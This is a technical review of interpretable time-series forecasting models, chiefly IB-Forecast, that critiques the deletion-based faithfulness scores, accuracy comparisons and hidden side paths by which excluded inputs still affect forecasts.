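In a concept bottleneck, the designer chooses the concepts before training, whereas TimeSAE's concepts come without names and people name ProtoTS's prototypes after training. One part of the network estimates a value for each concept, such as "promotion" or "recent growth", and another part computes the forecast from those values. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, list a transformer of this type by van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2025) among the interpretable forecasters. They write that research on interpretable forecasters failed to test whether the exposed parts are faithful explanations, but they overlook PatchDecomp's deletion test.

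A concept's name is only a label unless training ties its value to something measurable. The usual way is to add a second term to the loss:

$$L = \sum (y - \hat{y})^2 + \lambda \sum_k (c_k - \hat{c}_k)^2$$

where $c_k$ is the recorded value of concept $k$, $\hat{c}_k$ is the network's estimate and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. The shop can take weekdays from the calendar and promotions from its records, but someone would have to label less obvious concepts by hand, such as customers stocking up before a price rise.

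If the forecast depends only on the concept values, the user sees everything that affects it. But transformers normally have connections that carry information around each layer, so a concept layer inside one is a true bottleneck only if the designer blocks them.

The other bypass, a form of signalling, runs through the concept values themselves. Suppose the network outputs 1.00 for "promotion" when sales are growing and 0.98 when they are shrinking. The concept loss barely changes, because the squared error is only 0.0004. But the next part of the network can multiply the difference by 1,000 and add 20 sales to the forecast. The user sees "promotion: yes" in both cases and has no explanation for the extra 20.

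To check whether yes-or-no concept values contain information that their names do not describe, a developer can round them to 0 or 1 before the network computes the forecast. If the forecasts become much less accurate, the values contained such information.

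## IB-Forecast: built-in and post-hoc explanations under one test

Developers of built-in explanations have mostly tested them one model at a time, if at all. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on TimeX++, ran the same deletion test on built-in and post-hoc explanations of forecasts. They also introduced IB-Forecast, a model that selects a small part of the recent past and forecasts from it. IB-Forecast scored highest on all three datasets in the test and was about as accurate as the best black-box model. But the test suits IB-Forecast better than its competitors, and readings outside the selected part can still affect its forecasts.

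### How IB-Forecast makes a forecast

IB-Forecast first removes what is normal for a series, so that the explanation only has to cover what is unusual about the current window. For each variable, it subtracts the window's mean $\mu$ and divides by the window's standard deviation $\sigma$. It then subtracts a learned seasonal profile $Q$, which has one typical value for each step of a cycle, such as each hour of the day:

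$$D = \frac{X-\mu}{\sigma} - Q_{\text{past}}$$

Suppose a shop's recent sales have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and a typical Saturday in the profile is one standard deviation above the mean, at 120. Last Saturday the shop sold 150, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the deviation $D$ is $2.5 - 1 = 1.5$.

IB-Forecast then cuts the deviations into patches of 12 consecutive readings. The electricity-transformer data ETTh1 have seven variables, so a 96-hour window gives 56 patches. The gate network, a small transformer model, gives each patch's gate a probability of being open. In the finished model, a gate opens if its probability is above 0.5. If the gate stays closed, IB-Forecast replaces the patch with zeros, which amounts to assuming that the series followed its usual pattern there.

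Another network, the readout $f$, predicts the future deviations from the open patches. IB-Forecast then restores the season, scale and level:

$$\hat{D} = f(m \odot D), \qquad \hat{Y} = \sigma\,(\hat{D} + Q_{\text{future}}) + \mu$$

Here $m$ is the mask of open and closed gates. If last Saturday's patch is open and the readout predicts that a third of the deviation will persist, the forecast for next Saturday is $20 \times (0.5 + 1) + 100 = 130$. If the patch is closed and the readout predicts no deviation, the forecast is 120.

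Training minimises

$$L = \lVert \hat{Y} - Y \rVert^2 + \beta \sum \text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda_b\,(\bar{p} - \rho)^2 + \lambda_{tv}\,\text{TV}(m)$$

The KL term is TimeX's mask penalty, with $\pi$ as the target probability. The TV term favours unbroken stretches, like TimeX's connection loss. The budget term is new and keeps the average probability $\bar{p}$ close to a share $\rho$ that the user chooses, which was 0.2 in the explanation tests.

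The budget limits the average gate probability, not the number of open gates. If every gate had a probability of 0.1, the average would match a budget of 0.1, but no gate would open. This may be why all the gates closed on ETTh1 when Zheng and colleagues set the budget to 0.1 or less.

As in TimeX, one mask covers the whole forecast. Zheng and colleagues tried an extension that would link patches to particular parts of the forecast, but dropped it because it worked on artificial data and contributed nothing on real data. The readout forecasts each variable only from its own patches, so one variable can affect another's forecast only by changing which gates open.

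### Accuracy and the budget

The table gives forecasting errors on standardised data, averaged over five datasets and four horizons from 96 to 720 steps.

| Model | Built-in explanation | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TQNet | no | 0.343 | 0.364 |
| IB-Forecast | yes | 0.344 | 0.364 |
| CycleNet | no | 0.347 | 0.366 |
| PatchTST | no | 0.356 | 0.372 |
| PatchDecomp | yes | 0.358 | 0.377 |
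| DLinear | yes | 0.407 | 0.418 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | yes | 0.420 | 0.414 |

Much of IB-Forecast's accuracy comes from the seasonal profile, an idea that Zheng and colleagues took from CycleNet. When they removed the profile, the squared error on ETTh1 at 96 steps rose from 0.388 to 0.428. PatchDecomp has no such profile, so its 4% higher overall error may have little to do with how it explains its forecasts.

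The accuracy figures probably don't come from the same trained models as the explanation scores. Zheng and colleagues write that they used the budget of 0.2 for the explanation studies and only the mask penalty elsewhere. For ETTh1 at 96 steps, the error in the accuracy results is 0.382, compared with 0.388 for the sparse model used to study explanations and 0.380 for a version with every gate open.

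The difference is small but enough to affect the ranking. At the budgets used for explanations, the squared error exceeded that with the full input by up to 3.4% on ETTh1, 3.5% on ETTm1 and 2% on the weather data. The absolute error was up to about 6% higher. Adding 3% to the overall error of 0.344 gives 0.354, which is closer to PatchTST and PatchDecomp than to TQNet.

Tighter budgets raised the error surprisingly little. On ETTm1, with 3% of the patches open (fewer than two of the 56), the error was about 6% above that of the full-input model. Most of the accuracy must then come from the level, scale and season plus one or two patches. The error with every gate closed would show how much the patches add.

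IB-Forecast's behavior without a budget is less clear. In the experiment that varied the budget, the unconstrained model used about 20% of the input on ETTh1, but in the ablation study, removing the budget opened every gate.

Zheng and colleagues' results on larger datasets do not fully support their conclusion that the explanations do not reduce accuracy. IB-Forecast's squared error was 2.4% higher than TQNet's on electricity use, 3.0% higher on solar power and 9.0% higher on road traffic (862 variables). Doubling the width or depth of the gate network hardly changed the traffic result. The cause may be that the readout treats each variable separately, while TQNet is designed to use the relationships between variables.

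All these models used windows of 96 readings. When Tomioka and Yoshimura gave PatchDecomp 512 readings, its average error on ETTh1 was 0.38, compared with 0.46 in Zheng and colleagues' rerun. On ETTm1 it was 0.57, compared with 0.38 in the rerun. The two experiments also differ in other settings, but both differences in error are far larger than any gap between IB-Forecast and the black boxes.

### The matched-budget score

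The test builds on two measures that *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed for text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is how much the prediction changes when the selected words are deleted. Sufficiency is how much it changes when only the selected words remain, so a lower value is better. *ERASER* called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not claim that these measures were the best.

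For forecasts, Zheng and colleagues divide both changes by the change from deleting everything. The published results for DLinear fit squared changes, which give

$$\text{comp} = \frac{\lVert \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{\text{without}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{\text{none}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{suff} = \frac{\lVert \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{\text{only}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{\text{none}} \rVert^2}$$

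where $\hat{y}$ is the original forecast, $\hat{y}_{\text{without}}$ the forecast without the selected inputs, $\hat{y}_{\text{only}}$ the forecast from those inputs alone, and $\hat{y}_{\text{none}}$ the forecast with every input deleted. The matched-budget score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

Suppose a model forecasts 120 sales from the full window and 100 with everything deleted. The table compares two explanations that select the same number of inputs:

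| | Forecast without selection | Forecast from selection only | Comp | Suff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 102 | 116 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Poor explanation | 118 | 104 | 0.01 | 0.64 | −0.63 |

The budget is "matched" because every method selects as many inputs as IB-Forecast's mask opens in that window. Without this limit, a method could get a perfect score by selecting every input. IB-Forecast did that in the ablation study when it had no budget, and Zheng and colleagues rightly call its score of 1 vacuous.

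The test deletes an input by replacing it with its normal value. This is the seasonal profile at the window's level and scale for IB-Forecast, and the window's mean for models without a profile. The test keeps the original mean and standard deviation, so deleting a spike does not change how the model scales the remaining readings.

### Results on three datasets

Zheng and colleagues scored 96-step forecasts for 1,024 test windows per dataset. IB-Forecast opened 13.9% of the patches on ETTh1, 16.8% on ETTm1 and 20.4% on the weather data. TIMING is a version of integrated gradients for time series, and ExtremalMask resembles Dynamask but also learns replacements for the deleted values.

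| Explanation | Forecaster explained | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's own mask | IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| TIMING | IB-Forecast | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Integrated gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| ExtremalMask | IB-Forecast | 0.292 | 0.148 | 0.260 |
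| Random choice | IB-Forecast | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
| DLinear's weights | DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| PatchDecomp's contributions | PatchDecomp | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

Occlusion, which replaces one patch at a time and measures the change in the forecast, came closest to IB-Forecast's mask on ETTh1. On the weather data, DLinear trailed it by only 0.01.

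Random choice scores far below zero at these budgets, so a negative score does not mean that an explanation is worse than a random one. The Temporal Fusion Transformer's −1.478 needs particularly careful interpretation. Its comprehensiveness on ETTh1 was 0.798, higher than DLinear's 0.588, so deleting the inputs it weighted most did change its forecasts. But its sufficiency was 2.276, so keeping only those inputs moved the forecast further than deleting everything did. The model may simply respond erratically to a mostly flat window. Scoring randomly chosen inputs on the same model would help to settle this, but random choice was tested only on IB-Forecast.

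PatchDecomp did better than the Temporal Fusion Transformer in Tomioka and Yoshimura's deletion test. But with Zheng and colleagues' adjustment for how strongly each model reacts to deletions, PatchDecomp's comprehensiveness on ETTh1 was only 0.186. Its advantage does not seem to be general, though the results don't contradict each other because the datasets differ.

IB-Forecast's mask needs no extra computation, while occlusion took about as long as 46 forecasts and integrated gradients about as long as 91. But a company would have to replace its existing forecaster to get IB-Forecast's mask, whereas it can use occlusion on the one it already has.

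### Which explanations the test favours

The post-hoc methods were tested on IB-Forecast, a model trained to rely on a few patches. The results therefore show how well those methods recover the patches that IB-Forecast selects, and may be weak evidence of how well they explain an ordinary forecaster. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), a post-hoc method for a neural sales forecaster passed deletion and insertion tests overall, but its explanations were informative for only some series.

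If IB-Forecast's gates did not change in response to the deletions, its own mask would have a perfect score by design, an advantage no post-hoc method has. Deleting the open patches would leave the readout with only zeros, just as deleting everything does, so comprehensiveness would be 1. Keeping only the open patches would leave the readout's input unchanged, so sufficiency would be 0.

Four of the post-hoc methods were also at a disadvantage because they explained a slightly different model from the one in use. Gradients cannot pass through gates that are either open or closed, so Zheng and colleagues ran integrated gradients, TIMING, Dynamask and ExtremalMask on a version with partly open gates. Occlusion ran on the real model, which may be one reason it did well on ETTh1. The low scores of Dynamask and ExtremalMask are surprising, since Zheng and colleagues describe both as nearly optimal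 by construction for this kind of test. The altered gates could be part of the cause.

DLinear's result shows most clearly that the score does not measure faithfulness alone. Its weights describe its calculation exactly. But if a linear model makes a single forecast and the selected inputs account for a share $s$ of the total effect, then

$$\text{score} = s^2 - (1-s)^2 = 2s - 1$$

Suppose a forecaster averages the last ten days, and each day raises the forecast equally. With a budget of two days, $s$ is 0.2 and the score is −0.6, even though the explanation is accurate. The score is high only if both the explanation is right and the model relies on few inputs. Zheng and colleagues attribute DLinear's lower scores to influence that is spread across the window.

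The treatment of seasons adds to this problem because IB-Forecast gets the daily cycle from its profile, which the test never deletes, while its competitors have to get it from the readings. On ETTh1, the 13.9% budget allows an average of about 13 hours per variable, but a model that copies yesterday's pattern needs all 24. When Zheng and colleagues removed the profile from IB-Forecast, the share of open patches rose from 13.6% to 24.2%, or nearly one day in four. A fairer test would give every model the same seasonal profile or let each use the budget it needs.

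That ablation also raised the matched-budget score from 0.959 to 0.999, but the forecasts got 10% worse. With partly open gates, the score fell to 0.62, but the forecasts became slightly more accurate. The score and accuracy can therefore move in opposite directions.

A model's behaviour on altered inputs can change the score even if its explanations stay the same. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia and colleagues added a detector to a classifier of film reviews. When the detector recognised a review with the explanation removed, the classifier switched to another answer. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews did not change. IB-Forecast has no such detector, but the experiment is a reason not to compare scores across different models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*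 identifies a related problem on tabular data, where measures that reward short or sparse explanations gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones.

Zheng and colleagues cite TimeX and TimeX++ but did not test them, so their results cannot rank either method against IB-Forecast. *TimeSAE* lists map scores on ETTh1 of 0.416 for TimeX and 0.714 for TimeX++. These scores do not supply the missing comparison because, like the paper's other map scores, they have an unexplained, nearly constant ratio to the heartbeat scores.

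### How closed patches still affect the forecast

Zheng and colleagues' equations guarantee that the forecast depends only on the mask and the patches it includes, provided the level, scale and season are fixed. Their claim that "every excluded token is structurally prevented from influencing the forecast" (a token is a patch of one variable) is therefore too strong.

As in PatchDecomp, readings that the explanation leaves out can affect the forecast through the window's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a day for six days and 170 on the seventh. The mean is 110 instead of 100. Even if every gate is closed and the season is flat, the forecast rises by 10 because of a day that the explanation marks as unused. Zheng and colleagues list the level and scale as part of the context, so the user sees the 110, but the mask does not show which day raised it. The deletion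 test also misses this effect because it keeps the original mean and standard deviation.

Closed patches can also affect the forecast through the gate network, which processes the whole window before choosing which patches to open. For example, it could open last Saturday's patch only if the Saturday before was quiet, while keeping the earlier patch closed. The forecast would then depend on both Saturdays, but the mask would show only one. The same route allows signalling in TimeX.

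The published scores suggest that closed patches influence the gates. Sufficiency for IB-Forecast's own mask was 0.069 on ETTh1, 0.077 on the weather data and 0.133 on ETTm1. It should have been zero with fixed gates. The square roots of these scores imply that resetting the closed patches moved the forecast about 26% to 36% as far as resetting everything did. The context stayed fixed in this test, so the change must have come through the gates if the test worked as described.

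Zheng and colleagues do not discuss this route. Their formal definition avoids a contradiction by counting the mask itself as part of the explanation, but the mask doesn't show a reader why those gates opened. They also prove that opening more patches can never worsen the best possible forecast, but the proof assumes a fixed set of positions, while IB-Forecast chooses new ones for every window.

A user can check a particular forecast by changing a closed patch by a realistic amount, keeping the mean and standard deviation fixed, and running the model again. If different gates open and the forecast changes, the closed patch mattered. Repeating the test with a recalculated mean and standard deviation would show the total effect.

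### Planted evidence and the decoy

Zheng and colleagues also tested the explanations on artificial series, where they knew which readings affected the future. In one version, a short pulse changed the forecast. A second version added a decoy, a weaker and noisier copy of the pulse elsewhere in the window. The decoy helped predict the future but had no effect on it. In a third version, a gradual rise replaced the pulse. The table gives each explanation's AUROC for ranking relevant readings above irrelevant ones.

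| Series | IB-Forecast | PatchDecomp | Occlusion | Dynamask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.814 |
| Pulse and decoy | 0.878 | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.760 |
| Gradual rise | 0.689 | 0.554 | 0.650 | 0.559 |

IB-Forecast led in all three cases, but it also marked many irrelevant readings around the pulse. Its average precision there was 0.471, compared with 0.755 for PatchDecomp, which also had a lower forecasting error (0.16 versus 0.30). Zheng and colleagues consider this a worst case for a model with a budget, because all the useful evidence is in the few patches it has to find.

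IB-Forecast mostly ignored the decoy when $\beta$, the weight of the mask penalty, was 0.1. When $\beta$ was 0.02, it selected the decoy instead of the pulse, so its AUROC fell to between 0.09 and 0.36. Zheng and colleagues used 0.02 on all but one of the real datasets, and nobody can check for decoys this way on real data. A mask that marks the decoy may still be faithful if the forecaster uses the decoy, but it would not show what drives sales.

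### What built-in explanations cost in other studies

The best way to measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses by having a built-in explanation is to train it with and without one. van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, did this with Autoformer, a transformer forecaster. They trained one part of a layer to resemble a simple linear forecaster and another to represent the hour of the day. They left a third part unconstrained and removed the connection that lets information bypass the layer.

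With the concepts in the feed-forward part of the layer, the squared error rose by 12% on electricity-transformer data, 8% on illness data, 2% on exchange rates and 1% on weather. It fell by 26% on electricity use and 37% on road traffic, but the absolute error on road traffic fell by only 3%, so the squared error there may be a misprint. The free part could still carry unnamed information, so these figures may understate how much error a fully readable layer would add.

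*ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) measured how much worse forecasts become when such a side path is closed. The model forecasts air pollution in Beijing from named concepts, such as "is the sub-window cold?". A language model proposes the concepts and writes short programs that label the training data. The side path carries information the concepts miss, and a penalty controls how much the forecaster can use it.

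| Penalty on the side path | Error of the full model | Error without the side path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The most accurate version has an error of 12.71 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. Jiang and colleagues call this competitive with the 12.34 of XGBoost, the best black box at that station, but this version depends heavily on the side path. The readable version, which relies almost entirely on its concepts, has an error of 15.35, which is 21% higher than the most accurate version's and 24% higher than XGBoost's.

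Even the readable version relies on more than whether each concept is present. When Jiang and colleagues replaced its concept values with the correct yes-or-no labels, the error rose from 15.4 to 23.3. They suggest that the values capture degrees, such as very cold versus slightly cold. The values could also contain information unrelated to the concept, and this test cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

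Jiang and colleagues also found a side path in ProtoTS, which Peng and colleagues present as both highly accurate and interpretable. According to Jiang and colleagues, ProtoTS multiplies each prototype's curve by the weight that the user sees and by an extra factor from an opaque network. In their experiments, the 12 prototypes had nearly equal average weights, and most of the information about the current window came through the extra factor. Forcing the weights to differ made the forecasts noticeably less accurate. The mixture of typical curves may therefore explain less of a ProtoTS forecast than it appears to.

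The loss of accuracy thus depends on how much of the forecast has to pass through the readable part. De Felice and colleagues, who think the trade-off is overstated, also question whether the accuracy gains of deep forecasters reflect better generalisation or overfitting to benchmarks. In *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026) make a similar criticism of the datasets that Zheng and colleagues use, asking what has improved when squared error falls by 0.003 and citing evidence that no forecaster is the most accurate on every dataset and horizon. By that standard, the difference of 0.001 between IB-Forecast and TQNet is weak evidence that either model is more accurate.

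Zheng and colleagues' comparison also leaves out large pretrained forecasters such as Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a user would give up by choosing IB-Forecast over one of them. Each of these four models led at some point during four weeks of *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that adds new data every week.
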